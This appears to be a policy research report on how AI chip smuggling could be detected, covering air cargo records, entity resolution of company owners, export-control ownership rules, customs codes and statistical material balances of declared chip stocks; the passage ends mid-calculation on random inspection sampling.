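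The MSMT publishes reports on particular themes. Its first, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. According to Lloyd's List, it counted at least 64 voyages by four Russian-flagged cargo ships between the North Korean port of Rajin and Russia's Far East. The second covered cyber operations, and MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) covered workers abroad. The team relies on public sources and information from its member governments. Those governments all oppose North Korea's weapons program, which makes the findings easier for China and Russia to dismiss, even if they are correct.

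Meanwhile, foreign port calls by sanctioned ships linked to North Korea rose from four in 2019 to 25 in 2025, and researchers counted 91 suspected transfers at sea in 2025, the most in 11 years, according to Lloyd's List's *North Korea's sanctioned fleet more active after UN watchdog goes dark*. The researchers blame the loss of UN oversight, which may well have contributed. But North Korea also grew much closer to Russia in those years, and these counts can't separate the two causes.

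Governments still collect evidence and sometimes act on it. A joint statement on the German Federal Foreign Office's website cites images, reconstructed voyages, manipulated AIS signals and port calls to identify five ships involved in exporting North Korean coal and iron ore. It also says that a UN committee was still considering seven other ships that governments had nominated for sanctions in December 2025. *South Korea Confirms Detaining Vessel Smuggling for North Korea* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that South Korea has held a cargo ship at Pyeongtaek since March 2026, its first such action in more than two years. Cambodia has seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, according to a US government memorandum described in Kim's *Cambodia seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, US says* (2026).

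### A thousand servers on two aircraft

AI servers are far lighter than these cargoes. NVIDIA's specification for the DGX B300, a server with eight AI chips, gives a weight of 207.6 kg including the packaging. A Boeing 777 Freighter can carry 103 tonnes of paying cargo, according to Boeing (2008). For 1,000 servers, which contain 8,000 chips:

1,000 × 207.6 kg = 207.6 tonnes

207.6 tonnes ÷ 103 tonnes per flight = 2.02 flights

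Two full aircraft would therefore leave about eight servers behind. Space is less of a problem than weight, because the packages take up about 892 cubic meters and the two aircraft have 1,305. This assumes handlers can stack the packages. Each aircraft has 37 pallets, and eight packages fit side by side on a pallet, so without stacking each would hold only 296 servers and the delivery would take four flights.

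By comparison, the oil tanker *Smyrtos*, which British forces seized in the English Channel in 2026, still held more than 113,000 tonnes of oil that December (Schuler, 2026, *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil*). That is more than 500 times the weight of the thousand servers.

Not all AI hardware travels by air. *Air Cargo, Trade, and Economic Growth in 2025*, from IATA, the airlines' trade association, estimates that air carried 71.5% of trade in AI-related goods by value in 2025, based on 42 countries that account for 37% of world trade. The category is broad, and air's share was more than 99% for memory chips but 56% for servers. Trucks may explain part of the difference, since companies assemble some servers, such as the GB300 cabinet, in Mexico for the American market.

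AIS wouldn't help much with the servers that go by sea either. Their container would be one of thousands on the ship, which would follow its normal schedule whether or not it carried smuggled chips.

### What air cargo records contain

An air waybill describes the cargo and gives its weight, the number of pieces, and the airports of departure and destination. Freight forwarders often combine several customers' crates into one consignment. The airline's document, the master air waybill, may then name only the forwarders at each end and describe the cargo as a "consolidation." The forwarder's house air waybills name the actual shippers and recipients, so an investigator needs those to find out who is getting the servers.

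Customs offices also receive some cargo data in advance. For flights to the United States, officials must receive the names and addresses of the shipper and recipient, a description of the goods, the quantity and the weight before the cargo is loaded. Governments introduced such rules mainly to keep bombs off aircraft, but the same data could help them look for chips. But the data go to the country where the flight will land, so American officials would receive them for servers arriving from Taiwan but not for servers flying from Singapore to Hong Kong.

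Outsiders see even less, because American law gives trade-data companies access to the manifests of ships arriving in the United States but not the same access to aircraft manifests.

Most airliners broadcast their identity, position and altitude, so anyone can track them and easily check a waybill against the actual flight. If the waybill names a flight from Singapore to Kuala Lumpur on March 3, and the aircraft flew to Hong Kong that day, something is wrong with the paperwork. But a smuggler doesn't need to invent a flight or use an unusual route, because regular cargo flights already go to Hong Kong.

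Suppose a reseller in Singapore puts 40 diverted servers on one of those flights. They weigh 8.3 tonnes and, without any stacking, fill five of the aircraft's 37 pallets. The other 32 may hold phones, fruit and spare parts for other customers. The flight leaves on time, lands where the airline said it would, and looks like the previous day's. Its route doesn't show which pallets were on board, whereas an oil tanker's route usually shows where its oil went.

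The waybills are more promising than the flight path. If 40 pieces weighing 8,304 kg arrive in Singapore from the United States, and the same number and weight leave for Hong Kong four days later as "computer parts," software could easily flag the match. But it would need both waybills, and the reseller could defeat it by repacking. Each server weighs 168 kg without its packaging, so the shipment could leave at closer to 6,720 kg, or in several smaller lots. Someone still has to open the crates, as officers did when they seized servers at Kuala Lumpur airport.

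### Value per kilogram

Bulk cargo is easier to monitor because a smuggler has to move so much of it to make money. The table compares servers with oil and coal at illustrative round prices of $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $70 for a barrel of oil and $100 for a tonne of coal.

| Cargo | Value per kilogram | Weight of $400 million worth | What that amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers | About $1,900 | 208 tonnes | Two cargo flights |
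| Crude oil | About $0.51 | 783,000 tonnes | Seven cargoes the size of the one on the *Smyrtos* |
| Coal | $0.10 | 4 million tonnes | More than two and a half years of North Korea's exports |

The last comparison uses an estimate by South Korea's spy agency that North Korea exported 1.5 million tons of coal in 2025, reported in Yonhap's *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026). The exact prices hardly matter, because even if oil cost twice as much, a kilogram of server would still be worth nearly 1,900 times as much as a kilogram of oil.

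Trade statistics show a similar pattern without any assumed prices. In IATA's sample, AI-related goods made up 53.5% of the value of air cargo but only 7% of its weight. Air cargo as a whole accounted for 29.5% of the value of all trade and 0.8% of its weight, while sea cargo accounted for 44.4% of the value and 87.1% of the weight. The average kilogram of AI-related goods sent by air was therefore worth roughly 550 times the average kilogram sent by sea. The gap is smaller within air cargo, where Journal of Commerce (2026) reports that AI components are worth more than ten times as much per kilogram as online shopping parcels.

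A coal smuggler needs a port with loading equipment, a ship large enough to be visible in satellite images, and hours to transfer the cargo. At the prices above, the oil on the *Smyrtos* is worth about $58 million. Servers worth the same amount would weigh 30 tonnes, fit on 18 pallets and leave room on the aircraft for other customers' cargo.

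## How are the owners behind a shipment traced?

An air waybill for those 18 pallets might name the recipient as "Hongfa Computing (HK) Ltd." The name doesn't reveal who controls the company, and other records may spell it "Hung Fat Computing (Hong Kong) Limited." Before looking for the owners, an investigator has to do entity resolution, which means working out which records in different databases refer to the same person or company.

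### From two spellings to one company

Software first normalizes the names and addresses by converting them to lowercase and removing punctuation. It also replaces abbreviations such as "HK" and "Ltd." with a standard form, so that variants of the same name can match. C4ADS's *In China's Shadow* (2016), a study of North Korea's trading networks, looked for the owner of a ship called the *Pole Star*, listed as "Hong Xiang 66 (HK) Shipping Ltd." The Hong Kong registry had no company with that exact name, but it had "Hong Xiang 66 (Hong Kong) Shipping Ltd."

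Chinese names are harder to match because one name can have several Latin spellings. The characters 鸿发 become "Hongfa" in pinyin, the mainland's system for spelling Mandarin, and "Hung Fat" in the Cantonese spelling common in Hong Kong. The surname 张 may appear as Zhang, Cheung or Chang. Different names can also share a spelling, because forms usually leave out pinyin's tone marks. C4ADS writes the businesswoman Ma Xiaohong's name with 晓 in its text and 骁 in a table of share transfers, and both are spelled "xiao". Comparing the characters helps, once software has converted Hong Kong's traditional characters to simplified ones, but shipping papers often give only the Latin spelling.

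The next step, called blocking, limits which pairs the software compares. The 114,230 organizations in Gupta's *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) would make 6.5 billion pairs. Comparing only pairs that share a distinctive word reduced this to 1.5 million. "Hongfa" and "Hung Fat" share no such word, so the software would compare them only if it also looked for shared addresses or directors.

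Software then scores each remaining pair. A classic method, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969, asks how much more often a clue agrees when two records describe the same company than when they don't. Suppose that one candidate pair in 1,000 is a true match, and that past cases gave these figures:

| Clue | Agrees in true matches | Agrees in other pairs | Ratio |
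|---|---|---|---|
| Name, with both spellings converted to pinyin | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| Address | 70% | 7% | 10 |
| Director | 80% | 2% | 40 |

If all three agree, the software multiplies the ratios by the starting odds of 1 to 999:

odds = 1/999 × 30 × 10 × 40 = 12.0

probability = 12.0 ÷ (1 + 12.0) = 92%

An office might merge pairs automatically above 95%, reject them below 5% and have a person check the rest, including this one. A merged record should keep both spellings and the source of each, so that someone can undo a wrong merge.

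The 92% depends on how unusual the clues are. If the address belongs to a firm that provides addresses for hundreds of companies, perhaps 35% of wrong pairs share it, so the address ratio falls to 2 and the probability to 71%. If the director also has a very common name, such as Wang Wei, and 10% of wrong pairs agree on it, the probability falls to 32%. The method assumes that the clues are independent, but one firm may supply both the address and the director. Two sister companies can agree on all three clues, so a matching registration number is much better evidence than any of them.

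### How often matching goes wrong

Matching software can mistake two people for one. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men on a Pakistani list of banned persons who have the same name but different fathers and national ID numbers. A rule-based program that OpenSanctions, a provider of sanctions data, used in its daily work gave them a match score of 0.98 out of 1.

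Smith and colleagues tested that program and several language models on pairs of records that analysts had already judged. The error rates below follow from their published results:

| System | Different entities wrongly merged | True matches missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 62% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 6% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 8% |

The 62% looks bad because blocking had already removed the easy pairs and OpenSanctions set the program to catch nearly everything, since analysts would review the results. The last column somewhat overstates every system's performance, because a third of the pairs were true matches that followed automatically from other matches, and no analyst judged them separately.

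The test also provides little evidence about Chinese names, since only 0.4% of the records had a main name in Chinese, Japanese or Korean script. Changing the script can make a small model much worse at matching names. In *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B recognized 35.1% of matching pairs of names from a Marathi dataset when both were in Latin letters, but only 8.5% when both were in Devanagari, Marathi's usual script.

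Blocking, the initial search for possible matches, can miss more matches than the model that reviews the results. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, created 12,200 fictional bank customers, of whom 1,200 represented people on sanctions lists. A name search raised alerts, and three open-weight models decided which ones to pass to a human investigator. The models wrongly cleared 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed people the search had flagged. But the search missed 31% of the listed people whose Arabic names had a Turkish spelling, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman", so the models never reviewed them. A search for "Hongfa" could miss "Hung Fat" in the same way.

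The models saved work. The best model sent 7 of 1,653 innocent customers with alerts for review, compared with 298 for a simple date-of-birth rule. However, the rule missed no listed person once Huyut excluded 21 customers with wrongly generated dates. Huyut therefore recommends using the models only after a fixed date check, and having a person review every doubtful name.

### From matched names to an ownership graph

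The merged records form a graph. Each company, person, address and ship is a point, and each link has a label such as "director of", "owns 97% of" or "registered at". An investigator can start from the recipient on a waybill and move to its director, then to the director's other companies.

A new company that makes large purchases deserves a closer look, especially if it appeared just after a new restriction. For example, a California company accused of smuggling AI chips was formed 20 days after the license requirement began, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. But legitimate new data center companies also make large purchases.

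Another sign is a large number of companies at one address. C4ADS examined 160 Hong Kong companies connected to ships in North Korea's trade or to the directors behind them. Of the companies for which it had data, 76% gave the address of their company secretary. Hong Kong law requires companies to have a secretary, and they often outsource the role. Six secretarial firms represented 82 of the 160 companies. Companies with a share capital of one Hong Kong dollar, about 13 US cents, owned or managed 36 ships. C4ADS did not compare these figures with those of ordinary Hong Kong companies, so it is hard to know how unusual they are.

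A director shared with a sanctioned firm is usually a stronger sign, provided both records refer to the same person. C4ADS found that someone named Ma Xiaohong was behind a ceramics company that advertised aluminum oxide, which has uses in uranium enrichment, but it could not confirm that she was the businesswoman it was investigating.

Often nothing in the records of a parent company and its subsidiary connects the two. Gupta tested this with US government suppliers, which must report their ultimate parent. Some have names unrelated to their parent's, such as Blue Aerospace, which belongs to HEICO. Among such pairs, the best of five matching methods found 4.7% of the ownership links. A better matching model would hardly help, because seven blocking methods, which select the pairs to compare, would together have proposed only 6.8% of the links. The software needs a document that states who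 owns whom, such as the lists of subsidiaries that American public companies file with the securities regulator. Those lists confirmed 64% of the links Gupta checked between companies with unrelated names.

### How C4ADS traced North Korea's trading partners

C4ADS began its 2016 study with 39 ships that the UN panel of experts or the news site NK News had linked to North Korea. A shipping database listed the beneficial owner of only four, so the researchers looked up the companies that owned or managed the ships, found their directors and shareholders in company registries, and added those people's other companies and ships. The resulting network included 147 ships, 167 people and 248 companies.

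The *Pole Star* was traced to Ma Xiaohong, who chaired a Chinese trading group based near the North Korean border. Customs data from the company Panjiva showed that one of the group's firms, Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development, did $532 million of trade with North Korea between January 2011 and September 2015. Its exports included two shipments of aluminum oxide worth $253,219. Aluminum oxide also has many ordinary industrial uses.

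In September 2016, the same month C4ADS published its study, the United States sanctioned Dandong Hongxiang and brought criminal charges and a forfeiture case. Panjiva notes that the Chinese government took similar action. In C4ADS's follow-up study, *Risky Business*, Thompson (2017) counts 43 businesses in the network across six jurisdictions. According to Justice Department documents that Thompson cites, at least 22 companies had moved nearly $75 million through the US financial system, and the network had acted for a sanctioned North Korean bank.

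The registries and customs data helped identify the network's members but didn't contain these payments. American prosecutors probably also started on the case before C4ADS published, since a case like this takes more than a few weeks to prepare.

For the 2017 study, Thompson started from trade data instead of ships. Only 5,233 Chinese companies traded with North Korea from 2013 to 2016, compared with 67,163 that exported to South Korea in 2016 alone. Thompson searched the smaller group's exports for HS codes that can include missile parts. The largest such exporter in the sample was Dandong Dongyuan Industrial, which sent $790,000 of radio navigation equipment in June 2016. The HS code for that equipment also covers ordinary vehicle navigation systems.

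Chinese records showed that a man named Sun Sidong owned 97% of the company. Hong Kong records showed that he also owned the company that had previously owned the *Jie Shun*, a ship that Egypt seized in August 2016 with 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades hidden under iron ore. By then the ship belonged to a company owned by his business partner, Sun Sihong, whose home address was in the same apartment complex as Sun Sidong's.

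An email address in the Chinese registry also connected Sun Sidong's companies to Dandong Zhicheng, which handled 9% of North Korea's reported exports to China in 2016. Thompson cautions that a shared email address doesn't prove collusion. The US Treasury sanctioned Dandong Zhicheng in August 2017. It sanctioned Sun Sidong and Dandong Dongyuan that November.

Thompson thought that acting against several key companies at once could, in theory, collapse North Korea's whole overseas system. The increase in port calls by sanctioned ships up to 2025 shows that the system did not collapse. Tracing owners can identify a network, but its members may set up new companies.

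### What registries show today

C4ADS relied heavily on Hong Kong company data because they were much easier to get than data from other places. That advantage has shrunk since October 2022, when the registry stopped showing ordinary users the home addresses and full identity numbers of directors in new filings. This makes it harder to spot two directors who live in the same apartment complex, or to tell apart two people called Ma Xiaohong.

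| Place | What the public can usually see | Who can see the beneficial owners |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Basic company details, which vary by country | Authorities, businesses making required customer checks, and people with a legitimate interest |
| United States | State filings, many of which omit owners | Authorities and some banks, but American companies no longer have to report |
| Hong Kong | Directors and shareholders | Officials, who can inspect a register that each company keeps |
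| Singapore | Directors and shareholders, for a fee | Officials, through a central register |

The EU required its members to let anyone look up the beneficial owners of companies. Its highest court struck that rule down in November 2022 because it interfered too much with privacy. A 2024 directive restored access for people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering, and gave governments until July 10, 2026, to put this into national law.

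In the United States, a 2021 law required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, although the public could never see the data. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report. An American front company that buys AI servers therefore doesn't have to tell the Treasury who owns it.

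Even official ownership data can be unreliable. Gupta compared two published versions of the US supplier registry and found that they listed substantially different parents for 18.5% of 248 organizations. Some companies had changed hands between the two versions, while other entries were wrong.

Language models can extract more from filings, but their accuracy is mixed. Capozzi and Helbing (2026) used one to read Swiss company notices in German, French and Italian in *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis*. In a manual check of 120 notices, the model found 96% of the people mentioned in the text but only 65% of the additional companies. It found 48% of the links between a person or company and its role, such as owner or liquidator, and about 30% of the links it reported were wrong. An ownership graph consists largely of such links, so a person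 should check them before anyone refuses a sale.

### When half-ownership brings a restriction

The US government keeps lists of foreign companies that may not receive certain goods without a license. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended these restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies, even if it isn't on a list itself. Stakes are added together, so a buyer would be covered if one listed company owned 30% of it and another owned 25%. Indirect ownership counts too. If a listed company owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of Hongfa Computing, Hongfa is covered.

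The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents the extension as a relief for US-China relations.

If the rule returns, checking a buyer's name against the lists will no longer be enough. An exporter will need to identify the buyer's shareholders, their shareholders, and the size of each stake. A listed owner could still avoid the rule by reducing its stake to 49% or by registering part of it in someone else's name.

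Ownership already matters under the November 2026 chip rule, whatever happens to the 50% rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the chip rule requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. If an American chip seller's customer in Malaysia rents servers to another company, the seller may therefore have to find out who owns that company.

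## How would a declared stock of chips be balanced against shipments?

Ownership records can reveal who is behind a purchase, but not how many AI chips a country has. To check that number, inspectors would draw up a material balance of the year's arrivals and departures. Any quantity left over is the unexplained difference:

unexplained difference = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements − declared closing stock

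### Eight thousand missing chips

Take a country that makes no AI chips of its own and has this year's figures:

| Term | Chips | Record that would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 40,000 | Last year's inventory, ideally one that inspectors have checked |
| Plus production | 0 | Output records of chip plants and of the companies that package the chips |
| Plus imports | 75,000 | Import entries, compared with the exporters' filings abroad |
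| Minus exports | 5,000 | Export filings, including those for re-exports |
| Minus retirements | 2,000 | Recyclers' receipts, or a report from someone who watched the destruction |
| Minus declared closing stock | 100,000 | Inventories from every data center and warehouse |
| Unexplained difference | 8,000 | |

The country should have 108,000 chips but declares only 100,000. The other 8,000 may have left the country without an export filing or be running in an undeclared data center. The gap could also have more ordinary causes. Some chips may have been in a customs warehouse on December 31, already counted as imports but not yet in any operator's inventory. An operator may also have thrown away broken boards without keeping a receipt.

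The opening stock is hardest to establish in the first year, when there is no earlier inventory. If the country leaves 10,000 old chips out of its first declaration and every later one, they will never show up as a difference, because the balance only tracks changes in the stock.

A balance can also close when someone is cheating. If smugglers bring 8,000 chips into a country labeled as office chairs and hide them, the chips are missing from both the import figure and the closing stock, so the two omissions cancel out. The gap would appear in the balance of the country the chips came from, if that country recorded their arrival. An inspector looking for chips smuggled through Malaysia to China would therefore learn more from Malaysia's balance than from China's.

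Inspectors would need a separate balance for each model of chip. Otherwise an operator could send 1,000 new chips abroad, replace them with 1,000 smuggled older ones, and still have the right total. Inspectors can then convert the count for each model to H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, and add them up.

### How large a difference would matter?

Even an honest country's balance will rarely be exactly zero, because the figures in it contain errors. Whether 8,000 missing chips are suspicious depends on the balance's standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically is from the true value.

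Suppose that only the import figure is uncertain. If inspectors estimate it from the dollar value of shipments, with a standard error of 10%, that error is 7,500 chips. The unexplained 8,000 chips are then about one standard error, too small a difference to prove anything, because an honest country would show one at least that large about 14% of the time. If inspectors instead have records of individual units that are accurate to 0.5%, the standard error is 375 chips. The same difference is then more than 21 standard errors, far too large to be due to chance.

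Inspectors also have to decide when to raise an alarm. If they accept a 5% false-alarm rate, meaning that one honest balance in 20 sets off the alarm, they should set the threshold at 1.645 standard errors. To be caught 95% of the time, a diversion has to exceed that threshold by another 1.645 standard errors:

smallest reliably caught diversion = (1.645 + 1.645) × standard error = 3.29 × standard error

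| | Imports inferred from dollar values | Imports counted from per-unit records |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 7,500 chips | 375 chips |
| 8,000 chips in standard errors | 1.07 | 21.3 |
| Alarm threshold | About 12,300 chips | About 620 chips |
| Smallest reliably caught diversion | About 24,700 chips | About 1,230 chips |

With dollar values, someone who really diverted 8,000 chips would have only a 28% chance of setting off the alarm.

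Better import records help until another figure becomes the weak point. Independent errors combine like the sides of a right triangle:

total standard error = √(error₁² + error₂² + …)

If the opening stock in the example has a standard error of 2%, or 800 chips, the total standard error with per-unit import records rises from 375 chips to about 880. The smallest diversion that can be reliably caught then rises from 1,230 chips to about 2,900. Improving the import records further would hardly lower it.

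If the percentage error is fixed, larger diversions can also go undetected in countries that import more. For a country that imports a million chips, an error of 0.5% is 5,000 chips, and the smallest diversion that can be reliably detected is about 16,500 chips. If dollar values were used instead, with a 10% error, it would be about 329,000 chips.

### Turning customs records into chips

A 10% error may be optimistic, because most customs records don't count chips. Inspectors first have to separate AI servers from other computers, and even the most detailed American customs code, at ten digits, doesn't make that distinction. U.S. Customs and Border Protection put the GB300 cabinet, one of the most powerful AI systems on the market, with 72 AI chips, under code 8471.50.0150. Three days later the agency gave the same code to an ordinary Dell server (*The tariff classification of a data processing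 server from Poland*, 2026). In April 2026 it also used the code for five gaming computers from Canada (*The tariff classification, country of origin, and eligibility*, 2026).

AI hardware can also enter under several other codes:

| Code | AI hardware it can cover | Other goods it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Complete AI servers, and the trays that go into them | Ordinary servers, gaming computers |
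| 8471.80 | AI chips inside other computer units | Many other units that work with a computer |
| 8473.30 | Accelerators and graphics processors that connect to a computer | Parts for all kinds of computers |
| 8542.31 | Bare graphics processors, before anyone mounts them on a board | Other processors, and controllers for all sorts of devices |

In *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022), for example, U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified an accelerator chassis, which connects to a server and speeds up AI calculations, as a computer part under 8473.30. The American tariff has a separate ten-digit line for bare graphics processors, but it covers chips for video games as well as AI.

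After finding the right shipments, inspectors may still have to estimate the number of chips from the shipments' dollar value. Suppose the records show $3.75 billion of AI servers, and inspectors assume a price of $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server. They would estimate 75,000 chips. The actual number would be about 83,300 if the importers paid $45,000 per chip, or about 68,200 if they paid $55,000. Even if the $50,000 price were right, the estimate would be 7,500 chips too high if $375 million of the total was for ordinary servers recorded under the same code.

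More shipments don't necessarily improve such an estimate. If inspectors made independent 10% errors on 100 equal deliveries, most of the errors would cancel, and the total would be off by only about 1%. But if they assume the wrong average price, they make the same error on every delivery, and those errors don't cancel.

Re-exports can also distort the balance. The trays of a GB300 cabinet cross one border into Mexico and another into the United States, so a sum of world trade counts the 72 chips twice. Mexico's own balance still works if its records include both the arrival and the departure, and if inspectors count chips instead of trays and cabinets. The balance is wrong when a country records only one of the two. Suppose the 5,000 exported chips in the worked example passed through a free zone, and the country's statistics counted them when they arrived but not when they left. The unexplained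 difference would grow from 8,000 to 13,000, enough to trigger the alarm even with the less accurate dollar values.

Parts shipped separately can have the opposite effect. If 4,000 of the 75,000 imported chips arrived on boards under 8473.30 and a local company built them into servers, they would be in the closing stock. Inspectors who counted only imports under 8471.50 would leave them out of the import total and find 4,000 chips unexplained instead of 8,000. Counting every shipment under 8473.30 would include those chips, but also many ordinary computer parts.

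### Will AI hardware get its own code?

The United States has already created one customs category that depends on a chip's performance. Since January 15, 2026, it has charged a 25% duty on certain advanced chips and on products containing them. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026), importers must add heading 9903.79.01 to the usual code if a chip falls within either of two ranges:

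| Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth, in gigabytes per second | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia's H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD's MI325X |

A chip's total processing performance is roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. For the H200, this is about 990 × 16, or 15,840. ECIA, a trade association for the electronic components industry, says the ranges are meant to capture advanced chips such as these two.

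Counting imports under these headings would miss some AI chips. The chips in a GB300 have a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second, which is above both ranges, so the cabinet would go under 9903.79.02, the same heading as a gaming computer. H200s for large American data centers, research, repairs and several other uses have their own duty-free headings, so an importer can avoid the 25% duty by claiming the wrong use. Still, the duty shows that a customs office can require importers to report technical details that the HS code leaves out.

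The United States could also improve its ordinary codes without waiting for other countries. USITC's *484(f) Committee* describes a group from the U.S. International Trade Commission, the customs agency and the Census Bureau that can add ten-digit import and export codes and change the units in which companies report quantities. The group could, for example, create a code for AI servers and require companies to report the number of chips in each shipment. One GB300 cabinet would then appear as 72 chips, which would solve most of the conversion problem in American records. Other countries' records would stay the same unless their governments made similar changes.

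An international code for AI hardware would take longer. Governments have already accepted the next edition of the Harmonized System, which takes effect on January 1, 2028, and contains 428 new subheadings. The World Customs Organization's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028* describes the major changes, which cover goods such as vaccines, dietary supplements and plastic waste, but not AI hardware. On the usual five-year cycle, the edition after that would take effect in 2033.

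The U.S. International Trade Commission has begun asking for specific changes to the international headings and subheadings for that edition (Federal Register, 2025). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *ITC seeks input on future changes to Harmonized System* gives October 1, 2027, as the suggested deadline. The request covers new products and technologies in general, so someone would still have to propose a code for AI hardware and win international agreement to it.

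Customs officials wrote the new codes for plastic waste to match the categories in the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste, so a treaty on AI chips might lead to matching codes as well. But the technical work on the 2028 edition took from 2019 to 2025. Nvidia's H100 came out in 2022 and had several successors before that work was finished.

### Chips that never cross a border

Even perfect customs codes wouldn't help with chips that a country makes and uses itself. Wasil and colleagues regard this as a main weakness of customs data, and give local manufacture and the use of older chips as the two ways to evade it. They say that a surge in imports of AI hardware, far beyond what a country's declared data centers need, would indicate a violation. That is too strong, because companies may also stock up before a new tariff or export rule. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that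 it is hard to tell which parts are for authorized uses.

A government can do only part of a customs analysis without the suspected country's permission. The United States can search its own export filings, but it would need China's cooperation to see Chinese import entries. For shipments from Taiwan or Malaysia, it would need those governments' records.

Wasil and colleagues use Blue Lantern as their precedent, an American program in which officials check particular arms sales before and after shipment. It isn't a material balance, so it shows that a government can follow individual exports to their users, but not that it can spot diversion in national totals. Wasil and colleagues don't estimate how large a diversion customs data could reveal.

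China is the most important case of domestic production, and outsiders have disagreed about how many chips it makes. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number, which implies about 300,000 in 2025 for the 910C alone. The two figures for 2025 differ by at least 100,000 chips, as many as the entire declared stock in the worked example. Both are also more than a year old, and Chinese output may well have grown since.

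Some of the disagreement may come from counting different units. Each 910C combines two large pieces of silicon, and Huawei has sold a similar piece on its own as an older model, the 910B. A count of silicon pieces could therefore be twice as high as a count of finished 910Cs.

Uncertainty about production can easily exceed all the other uncertainty in the balance. Suppose the country in the example also made 200,000 chips, and outsiders could estimate that number only with a standard error of 25%, or 50,000 chips. Even if they knew every other figure exactly, the smallest diversion they could reliably detect would be about 165,000 chips.

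Trade data can sometimes set an upper limit on production, because chip plants may depend on imported machines, chemicals or memory. For example, if each AI chip needed eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a country that imported 800,000 stacks could make at most 100,000 chips from them. The limit would be higher if the country also had older stocks of memory or made its own.

Inspecting the plants would be more direct. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use a plant's floor area and number of lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, to estimate the most chips it could have made. The actual number could be much lower, since a plant may run below capacity or use its machines for phone chips.

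### Computing without shipping

A company can also use chips abroad without importing any. If a Chinese company rents 8,000 AI chips in a Malaysian data center, it sends data and instructions and receives results over the internet. The chips correctly count toward Malaysia's balance and not China's, but neither balance shows that a Chinese company is using them.

Renting chips abroad breaks no rule if a country agreed to limit the chips on its territory. But if it agreed to limit the computing available to its companies, the balance would miss the violation, however good the customs records were. The November 2026 American rule already covers some rentals of this kind.

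A declaration would have to specify whether it counts chips by location, owner or user. For example, 20,000 chips might be located in Malaysia, owned by a company in Singapore and used by a customer in China. If each country chose its own definition, all three might declare the chips, or none might. Shipping records can help establish location and sales invoices can help establish ownership, but identifying the user would require rental contracts, bills and the data center's logs.

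### Baker's accounting design

Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control includes a design for AI chip accounts that covers both production and trade. Under the treaty it assumes, countries would give an international organization the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and report the machines that make such chips. Data-center chips would be allowed only in production plants, data centers, storage sites or places that destroy old chips, or in transit between them for a limited time.

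The aim is to detect large numbers of chips that are at undeclared places or lack the design features the treaty requires. Baker treats a serious violation as one involving between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year, and notes that Google trained its PaLM language model on about 6,000 chips over two months. Those numbers need updating, since each newer chip does more work but the largest training runs use far more computing. They are still useful for judging the worked example, in which a balance based on dollar values would catch a diversion of 10,000 chips, the low end of Baker's range, only about 38% of the time, while per-unit records would almost certainly catch it.

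Baker goes through the ways in which chips could go missing and suggests checks for each:

| What a cheater might do | How inspectors could detect it |
|---|---|
| Report too little output from a declared chip plant | Sensors on the machines, the plant's purchases of materials, and continuous checks of what leaves the site |
| Install undeclared machines at a declared plant | Inspections, comparison of the building with its declared design, and records of equipment sales |
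| Build a secret plant | Satellite images, suppliers' sales records, and inspections of suspicious sites |
| Remove chips from a data center or storage site | Random checks that listed chips are there, and video surveillance |
| Divert chips on the road | Video during transport, and checks at the next declared site |
| Pretend to destroy old chips | Inspectors who watch the destruction, or a waiting period until the chips are obsolete |

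The design also includes checks for chips that have already reached an undeclared place. Satellite images and equipment purchases might reveal a secret data center. At a declared data center, inspectors would count the chips in the server rooms, look for hidden rooms and watch the exits so that nobody could move chips out before they were counted. Operators might also have to keep new chips for a minimum time, because otherwise they could claim that any chip an inspector asked to see had just been shipped elsewhere.

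Random checks are cheap because inspectors need to find only one missing chip. For a single round of inspections, Baker's formula is:

chips to examine = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

Here p is the desired chance of detection, M is the number of chips in violation and N is the total from which inspectors choose. Suppose the country in the worked example diverts 8,000 chips but declares a closing stock of 108,000, so that its balance comes to zero. Missing chips then make up 7.4% of the declared stock. With p at 95%, the formula gives:

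ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 8,000/108,000) = 38.9

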